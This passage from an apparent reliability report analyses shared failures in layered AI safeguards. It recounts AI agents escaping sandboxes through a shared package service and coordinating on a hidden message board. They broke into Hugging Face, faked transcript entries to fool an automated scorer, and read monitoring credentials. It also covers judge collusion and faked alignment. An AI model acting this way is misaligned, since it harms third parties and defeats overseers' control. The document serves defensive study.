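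Maintenance may also have been a coupling factor between the two faults in Azurescape, since Microsoft was running old versions of both runc and Kubernetes in the same service. But Microsoft had fixed one important Kubernetes flaw in its own programs, and the exposed credential was a design mistake that updating runc would not have corrected.

### Whether detection failed too

OMIGOD is the clearest case of a flaw that threatened both isolation and detection. An attacker who used it to gain full control of a machine could also have stopped the security software there or changed the logs. Wiz reported attempted attacks but did not report that any attacker had done either.

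In Azurescape, Unit 42 gained control of a whole cluster and noted that a skilled attacker would next study Microsoft's detection systems to avoid them. Neither its account nor Wiz's accounts of CosmosEscape, Hugging Face and Replicate describe an attempt to switch off the provider's detection systems. This is only weak evidence that detection would have survived a real attack, because researchers who want to report a flaw have little reason to sabotage a provider's monitoring.

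Some evidence suggests that detection was already poor. Microsoft dates its response to both Cosmos DB breaches from the researchers' reports, not from an alarm of its own. After ChaosDB it considered more monitoring for unintended access to data, and after CosmosEscape it added more detection. In both cases Microsoft could use its logs to trace what the researchers had done, but the logs apparently hadn't prompted anyone to act in time. Its finding that nobody else had used the flaws is only as reliable as those logs, and its statements leave open whether an attacker with administrator access could have altered the logs.

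### A biased sample

The example company cannot use these cases to estimate how often isolation fails. Researchers who try to break into a service and fail rarely write about it, and criminals who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Providers may also find and fix flaws without announcing them. Nobody outside these companies knows how many attempts there were, and a failure rate cannot be calculated without that number.

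The sample also depends on who was looking for flaws. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, disclosed seven of the fifteen cases. Four cases involved Microsoft's Azure, which could reflect weaker security, more attention from researchers or greater willingness to allow publication. The sample probably also exaggerates how often a single fault is enough to breach isolation, because flaws stopped by a second barrier attract less interest. Unit 42's escape from its container, for example, would have received little notice if the virtual machine had kept it from reaching other customers.

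## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Researchers carried out most of the cloud breaches and stopped once they had proved their point, so those breaches provide little evidence of what happens when an intruder keeps going and the defenders have to notice. A 2026 incident at OpenAI provides some evidence of this. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. In August 2026, OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which covers the break-in and the company's alerts and decisions.

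### The package service

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent's task is to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. Most of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But many tasks needed software packages, so containers could download them from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and stored copies, so the containers never had to contact outside sites. By design, many of OpenAI's training and testing jobs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

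The service did roughly the job of the example company's proxy, except that it also stored files and served many sandboxes at once.

### From the first messages to the July rebuild

On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed online files that it could not reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They needed no exploit, because the shared credential already let agents leave files where others could find them.

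By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests through the package service to any internet address. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July still did not know about the message board or its significance.

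On 26 June, ExploitGym agents used another flaw to give the shared credential administrator access, and were soon running their own commands on the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

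The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July, and a second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new jobs the shared credential and blocked the known route to administrator rights. It brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

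### The break-in at Hugging Face

Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents again reached the internet through the package service. Later that day they had a new message board, which stored messages in folder names.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and that night a second agent did the same. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out by exploiting the package service.

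On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access on several clusters in less than 13 hours. As in several of the cloud breaches, the agents relied heavily on stolen credentials. For example, they found a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it to get around the network limits protecting its code.

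Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package service. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store, used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a host, and gained control of a Kubernetes cluster. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

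### What METR found

OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

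The agents' main motive was apparently to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

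The number of agents affects the chance of a shared failure. Suppose OpenAI starts 10,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the package service. The chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. If that agent posts the method on a message board, every agent that reads the board can use it. So a company that runs many agents needs to know the chance that at least one of them will find the flaw.

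The investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined 7 to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which excluded how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. The researchers could not query the main model. With about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

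Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that it chose its own investigators and decided what they could see. The main consequence for the question of shared components is that almost all the evidence about which controls held comes from OpenAI.

### How each control performed

| Control | What happened | Part played by the package service |
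|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Failed from May, and again after the rebuild | Stored the agents' messages |
| Block on internet access | Failed in May, and again from 8 July | Sent requests for the agents |
| Limits on the shared credential | Failed on 26 June | Issued administrator rights by mistake |
| Sandbox around the agent's code | Failed on 9 July | None that OpenAI reports |
| Outbound network controls | Denied a direct connection on 9 July | Gave the agent another way out |
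| Security monitoring | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Its crash led to the second alert |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Not running on these tests | None |
| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | Switched off for these tests | None |

The first three rows are good evidence that one shared component can undermine several protections. OpenAI had put the agents in separate containers, blocked their internet access and given them only limited rights on the package service. All three restrictions depended on the package service working as OpenAI expected.

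The denied connection on 9 July shows why a second barrier did not help. Take an agent reaching the internet as the top event of a fault tree. Let V be the agent taking over its virtual machine, N the outbound controls failing, and R the package service sending the agent's requests to any address it chooses. The tree is:

T = R + V·N

On 9 July, V happened but N did not, so the agent could not get out directly. R was enough by itself. The network controls had to let the package service reach the internet to download packages, so they did not protect against misuse of the service.

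The rebuild did not change this tree. OpenAI fixed particular flaws and removed the shared credential from new jobs, but the sandboxes still shared the service, which still had internet access. Agents soon found another flaw that made R possible. Removing the credential also didn't keep the agents apart. As Wijk and colleagues explain, Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another, and writing to the new message board required only the access needed to install packages.

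### Many flaws instead of one

The incident is weaker evidence that one exploit can defeat every layer, because no single exploit did so. The agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in the package service, as well as the flaws at Hugging Face and the one in the Linux kernel. They took weeks to find these flaws, and the first message board did not depend on a flaw. In the nuclear guidance's terms, the package service was a coupling factor that exposed several protections to the same attackers, but the protections did not all fail from one root cause.

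Some controls held, including the outbound network controls. OpenAI reports that some of the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights also failed. At Hugging Face, one agent with a stolen machine credential could read that machine's details but not the cluster's secrets.

The first premise of the one-exploit argument, that every layer relies on the shared component, was also false. The security monitoring did not depend on the package service, and the service's crash helped expose the agents.

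But two findings suggest that containment and monitoring were less separate than the table implies. First, Wijk and colleagues found that agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so transcripts could show one command while the agents ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, all apparently small tests. Setting up the deception left visible traces, and the agents aimed it at the automated scorer, not at people.

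Even so, a single failure of containment also damaged the evidence a monitor would read. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the outside finding of false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless OpenAI means different logs.

The other finding is that the secrets agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no attempt to use them against the tool, which had already raised the alert by then. If agents had obtained the credentials a week earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the monitoring before it raised the alert. The credential store was a shared component that linked the monitoring tool to the systems it monitored, much like the service credential on the example company's server.

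### The response to the alerts

The monitoring tool, the outage, and the team that noticed the message board in May each gave OpenAI a chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Responders had most of the important facts by 27 June. The environment therefore had more monitoring than the recordings Keirstead described to The Stack in July.

The monitoring still had a serious gap. OpenAI lists no alert of its own between 5 July and 19 July, when its agents returned to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Alerts fired before and after the worst damage to another company, but apparently none fired while it was happening.

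The example company's fault tree has an event M, in which the monitor raises no alarm. After the incident, it also needs an event H, in which staff receive the alarm and let the activity continue. H can make every monitor that alerts the same people ineffective. Adding a monitor helps if staff dismiss alerts at random, since they may take the next one seriously, but it helps much less if they dismiss them all for the same reason. ExploitGym is supposed to produce hacking, which probably made real hacking easier to dismiss as expected, although OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

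The response was also slow. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, and in that time the agents took over the host and the cluster. A monitor that only alerts people gives limited protection against agents that can do this much before anyone intervenes.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its response and escalation were weak. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

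### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI had turned off several layers to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It ran the models without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, without the instructions its products give to models, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. A single decision, not a fault, removed all these layers, and the test then depended on containment and security monitoring.

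The incident therefore gives little evidence of how OpenAI's full set of product safeguards would have performed or how often such a set fails.

OpenAI tried to fill this gap afterwards by running auto-review on some of the recorded sessions. In preliminary experiments, it found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. With the instructions and scaffolding from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also reports that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

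These results make it plausible that the missing layers would have helped a lot. But the results are OpenAI's own, and the outside investigators did not check them. OpenAI had also improved its reasoning monitor after the incident specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitor would probably do less well on a new kind of attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not act on an alert.

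The results also do not show how often auto-review and the reasoning monitor would miss the same action, so it is unclear how much protection the monitor would add to auto-review.

### OpenAI's lesson

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. It advises companies to assume that any single control can fail and that agents may attack the controls. It also warns that harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap, so companies should keep testing whether their protections still work.

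OpenAI needed a barrier that would still have worked after agents took control of the package service, such as a separate firewall that let the service contact only a few approved package sites. OpenAI has since removed the service from this research environment and is adding separate layers of network isolation.

Detection lacked coverage more than independence. An earlier version of the reasoning monitor that OpenAI says would have caught the agents already existed, but OpenAI had mainly used it on internal coding work. Mitigation would be independent if stopping a test did not always depend on the same group of people reaching the right conclusion. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

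### Similar incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had provided the test environments. A configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, so the models got out without exploiting anything.

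Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in another test by the same partner. Nobody at either company noticed any of the four when they happened.

Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in these cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. Because of the same misunderstanding, Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, which encouraged them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The layers therefore shared a false belief as a cause of failure, rather than a software component. That belief left the internet block missing and weakened whatever restraint the models might have shown. It may also have made live monitoring seem less necessary.

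In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its later assessment revised that view. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, usually kept attacking when researchers replayed the incident with stronger evidence. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The safeguards on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, but a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor relied on the model's judgement.

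Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), and also confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model was taking a hacking test when it got onto the internet and broke into another organisation's systems through a security flaw. Irregular had again failed to block internet access because of a configuration mistake.

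OpenAI disclosed its own case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face incident. The model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target (Willison, 2026). Irregular said it had unintentionally given models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

Irregular was a shared supplier for three competing laboratories, as Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out. In reliability terms, it was a coupling factor between them. A laboratory could have kept all its own layers separate and still have been exposed through the testing firm it shared with its competitors. The companies' statements do not establish whether the same setting was wrong each time.

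The Moonshot case became known through Frontier Security, which was testing the Chinese laboratory's Kimi K3 model. The Next Web (2026) reports that a misconfigured sandbox had left outbound internet access open. Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the test's answers from a public website and read them, but did not break into anyone's systems.

Frontier had built the sandbox with testing software that came from the UK's AI Security Institute and is also used by other testers. Forkast reports a dispute over whether the software's configuration caused the escape. If an unsafe default setting was responsible, other testers could have the same gap without knowing it. If Frontier made the mistake in its own setup, it left a way out of the sandbox, and no shared component was at fault.

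In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident does not belong in this group because no sandbox failed to keep the model offline.

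## Whether different checks miss the same things

If the example company moved each of its four layers to a separate machine, with its own kernel, network path and credentials, no single takeover could defeat them all. But the layers could still miss the same harmful actions because they are alike. The command checker and the monitor, for instance, both use a language model to assess whether something looks harmful, and a well-disguised action may get past both. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program to guard against programming mistakes.

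### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run on every input, and the majority answer is used. The reliability its supporters predicted depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

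Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only once it had passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

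Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had analysed all affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Some came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision their programs used. More than one programmer allowed for only one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. This mistake caused 231 failures in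 one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

A shared mistake did not always cause many shared failures. The cosine mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions of this program did not fail independently, so anyone who assumed they did could overestimate the reliability of an N-version system. They did not conclude that the method was useless.

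### The dispute over design diversity

The method's defenders, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, that 200 tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

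In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder tests. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson also objected to counting identical faults, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data needed to test whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later collected such data for 20 programs written with a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

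Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. The objection has even less force for the example company's checks, because every check that misses a harmful action gives the same wrong answer, that the action is harmless.

The critics were partly right about the process. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared the NASA experiment with a later flight-control experiment that used UCLA's stricter method. In the NASA experiment, three programs voting together failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program. In the flight-control experiment, they failed about one-thirteenth as often, largely because the programs were better and shared fewer faults.

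Bishop also suspected that the missile program was close to a worst case, because its design can hide errors. A monitor that raises an alarm when it finds any one of several warning signs can hide errors in the same way. If its test for one sign is broken, it still raises the alarm when it finds another. A second monitor may have a different broken test, but both are most likely to miss actions with few other signs, so they tend to fail together even though their mistakes are unrelated.

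Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) that an average group of three programs failed one-nineteenth as often as an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed less than one six-hundredth as often.

Littlewood and colleagues were responding to Les Hatton's 1997 argument that three ordinary programs are more cost-effective than one excellent program, and increasingly so as the reliability target rises. The missile data supported this, since voting generally helped more without the worst programs. The NASA data showed the opposite pattern. Voting cut failures 64-fold in one of the conditions where programs failed often, but only twofold in the condition where they failed least. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in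 advance which pattern a new project will follow.

### Difficulty alone can cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams might fail together without sharing anything. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives the joint failure rate:

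P = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The multiplication rule gives the square of the average. The variance, which can't be negative, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. So on average, programs from separate teams fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise they fail together more often than the rule implies.

The same reasoning applies to AI judges. Suppose that a tenth of harmful actions are well disguised, and that each judge misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Two judges both miss 30.25% of the disguised actions and 0.25% of the others, which comes to 3.25% of all harmful actions. This is more than three times the 1% that the multiplication rule predicts, even though the judges share no code, machine or supplier and their misses on any given action are unrelated.

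Four such judges would together miss 0.92% of harmful actions, about 90 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent. This is close to the earlier 1% floor from the shared component, but here a fifth judge would still cut the rate to about 0.5%. An attacker could undo much of the benefit of having several judges by taking only disguised actions, because four judges together miss about 9% of these.

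Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method gets its own difficulty, θA or θB. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both:

P = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance between two layers' miss rates can be negative. Suppose the company pairs an AI judge with a set of fixed rules. The judge misses 55% of one tenth of harmful actions and 5% of the rest. The rules have the same miss rates, but the tenth they find difficult consists of different actions. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.75%, less than the 1% expected if they missed actions independently. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* concludes that redundant systems in general can, in theory,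 also do better than independence.

Bishop describes a real case in which two programs for protecting a nuclear reactor had faults affecting the same yes-or-no value. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the programs never both got the value wrong at once.

The theory does not specify which methods are different enough. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. These models may share training data, an ancestor model, a supplier or surrounding tools. Buying from two suppliers removes only some of this overlap, because both may have trained their models on the same public text. The overlap may make models fail together when they build, defend and test software, but Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has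 measured it across all three roles.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 23 models and three programming languages. Twelve combinations produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers in the 200 entry tests. They then ran the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs.

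| | Programs by students, 1986 | Programs by AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a single program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', and their joint failures exceeded the number expected if programs failed independently by a smaller factor. But voting cut the average number of failures only to about a third for the agents' programs, compared with one-nineteenth for the students'.

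Even that third makes the agents look better than they are. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average would be about 173 instead of 387. Voting easily removes failures of this kind, because two sound programs outvote the bad one.

Voting does not remove mistakes that most voters share. Ron and colleagues traced most of the faulty programs to two of the specification's 15 conditions, both about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. No group of three failed more than 419 times, and within each programming language there were exactly 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed. A single shared mistake probably explains most of these failures.

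Using a different language or agent often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had each failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The study covers one specification and one program per combination, and its models are no longer the newest. Ghanem cites another 2026 repetition with coding agents that also found substantial joint failure.

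Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, since 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The example company's stack should benefit more from diversity than a vote does, because a vote among three programs fails when two are wrong, while three checks fail only if all of them miss the action.

### AI judges and fixed rules

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, published in October 2026 by Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same harmful actions. Yang used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, 560 of them harmful enough that a check should block them. One of the five checks was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

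The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and one of the Anthropic judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, they would have both missed 1.4% of the actions. They both missed seven, or 1.3%. Two Anthropic judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%.

To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result. Let P be the joint miss rate and g the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number of *multiplication-equivalent layers* is:

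n = ln P / ln g

For the rule layer and the judge, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 0.119, and P is 0.0125. The ratio log P / log g is about 2.1, so the pair is equivalent to about two independent layers. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so the ratio is about 1.3. The second judge therefore adds about a third of what an independent layer would.

The 2.1 figure is based on only seven joint misses, and Yang's 95% interval for it is 1.7 to 2.5. The interval for the two judges is 1.2 to 1.5.

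If two layers miss exactly the same actions, n is 1. If their miss rates differ, n is higher than 1 even when the worse layer misses everything the better layer misses. When the miss rates are very different, an n of 1.7 could mean almost complete overlap.

Choosing judges from different suppliers helped little. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of examples. The DeepSeek and OpenAI judges together were worth about 1.3 layers if sending an action to a human reviewer counts as a miss. This assumption matters because the OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. That judge looks like the best one if reviewers stop all of those actions and an ordinary one if they stop none. OpenAI's staff let a flagged test continue in June 2026, so the company should not assume that review stops everything.

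A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, cutting its miss rate by a fifth on the stricter count, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together would have missed.

If the example company's command checker and monitor each miss 10% and overlap as much as Yang's two Anthropic judges, they jointly miss about 4.8%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Even if the container limits and the outbound filter fail independently, the joint miss rate for all four layers rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. The company's monitor also reads the kernel's record, which Yang's judges did not have, so the real overlap may be smaller.

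The study got its good result for rules without testing an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matches none of them. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the test for independence was inconclusive. The examples came from the project that built the rule layer, which had used some of them to tune its rules.

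Yang also ran the checks on 558 risky command scripts from another team. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and the three judges missed between 336 and 407 each. Two judges' misses again overlapped more than the rule layer's and a judge's did. But even the rule layer's and a judge's misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Yang's checks all judged the same fixed examples, but a real attacker changes approach when a check blocks an attempt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used automated searches that adapted to the safeguards they faced. They tested 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards were two text filters, a "guard" model that classifies requests and answers, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, an instruction that encourages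 refusal, and a program that combines the model's answers to several altered copies of a request.

They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker words a prompt separately for each
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt
- how much gets past the whole stack when the attacker targets it directly

The correlation formula for two layers applies only when both face the same input, so it can't use results from separately worded prompts.

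For separately worded prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how much two runs of the same search agree when there are no safeguards. The correlation averaged 0.620, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. They then compared 15 pairs of safeguards, leaving out pairs with the guard model, and found correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations are high, but they are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because no pair exceeded 0.620 by more than 0.026, a difference far too small to detect in this experiment.

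When they accounted for how hard each request was without safeguards, the average correlation among those pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation. On Llama-2, which refuses more often, difficulty explained only 34%, so the 71% does not carry over to other models.

When safeguards were tested on the same 800 prompts, one text filter and one detector had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the prompts. A company that measured only the correlation might conclude that the two had the same blind spot, when neither was doing anything.

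The assembled stack did worse than the separate tests suggested. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of the requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have expected 47%, the share that got past all six when each was tested separately. The best of the six let through 65% alone.

The stack let through about 2% with the guard model added, and the guard model alone let through about 3%. The other six therefore added little protection that the experiment could detect, but they did add false alarms. The full stack refused 83% of a set of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 26% for the guard model alone.

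The guard model's own figure depended on the attacker. A different search method with one-thirtieth of the budget got 19% of requests past it. These models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the company can test its own stack with the same comparison to undefended runs.

### Failure modes of alignment techniques

Besides adding checks around a model, developers can use *alignment techniques*, which aim to make the model itself behave safely. The agent and the AI judges that watch it may have had the same training, so a weakness in that training could affect both.

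Dung and Mai compared seven such techniques by judging which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from human feedback, learning from another AI's feedback, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. They judged that the last two, which both rely on AI systems for feedback, could fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback under five of those six. One is that the model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Another is that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.

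The remaining condition is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to undermine one system's oversight of another. At the example company, the checker would knowingly approve the agent's harmful commands. A test with stored examples like Yang's might not reveal this, because the checker could behave well whenever it had no agent to cooperate with.

Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising combination. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. They think a model that only pretends to be aligned might fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering should withstand collusion and several other conditions that threaten debate. Both could still fail if a model applies its safety training in unexpected ways in new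 situations. Of the seven techniques, only "Scientist AI", a proposed system that answers questions but pursues no goals, avoids that risk in their analysis, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

They say researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest. But their comparison of techniques is based on argument, and they call it exploratory. It lists conditions under which techniques might fail without estimating how likely those conditions are. Two techniques that share only one such condition may fail together more often than two that share five, if the one is likely and the five are rare.

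### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

In the programming experiments, researchers could read the code and find the mistakes that several programs shared. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI judges. There is good evidence that these judges fail together, but only weak evidence about why.

Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failure came from some actions being harder to detect, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and whether human review counted as a catch. The rest could reflect a shared mechanism, such as similar training, or difficulty that the measure missed. Yang also tested one possible mechanism, that encoded or otherwise disguised commands fool two judges at once. Pairs of judges missed such commands together less often than other harmful actions, but there were too few cases to be conclusive. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not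 attribute the overlap they found to any particular pair of safeguards either.

The company can measure how often its judges fail together without knowing why, but the right remedy depends on the cause. If the judges share a weakness from their training, a judge with different training should help. If some actions look harmless to anyone who reads only their text, every new judge will struggle with them too, and the company needs a layer that uses other evidence, as the container limits do.

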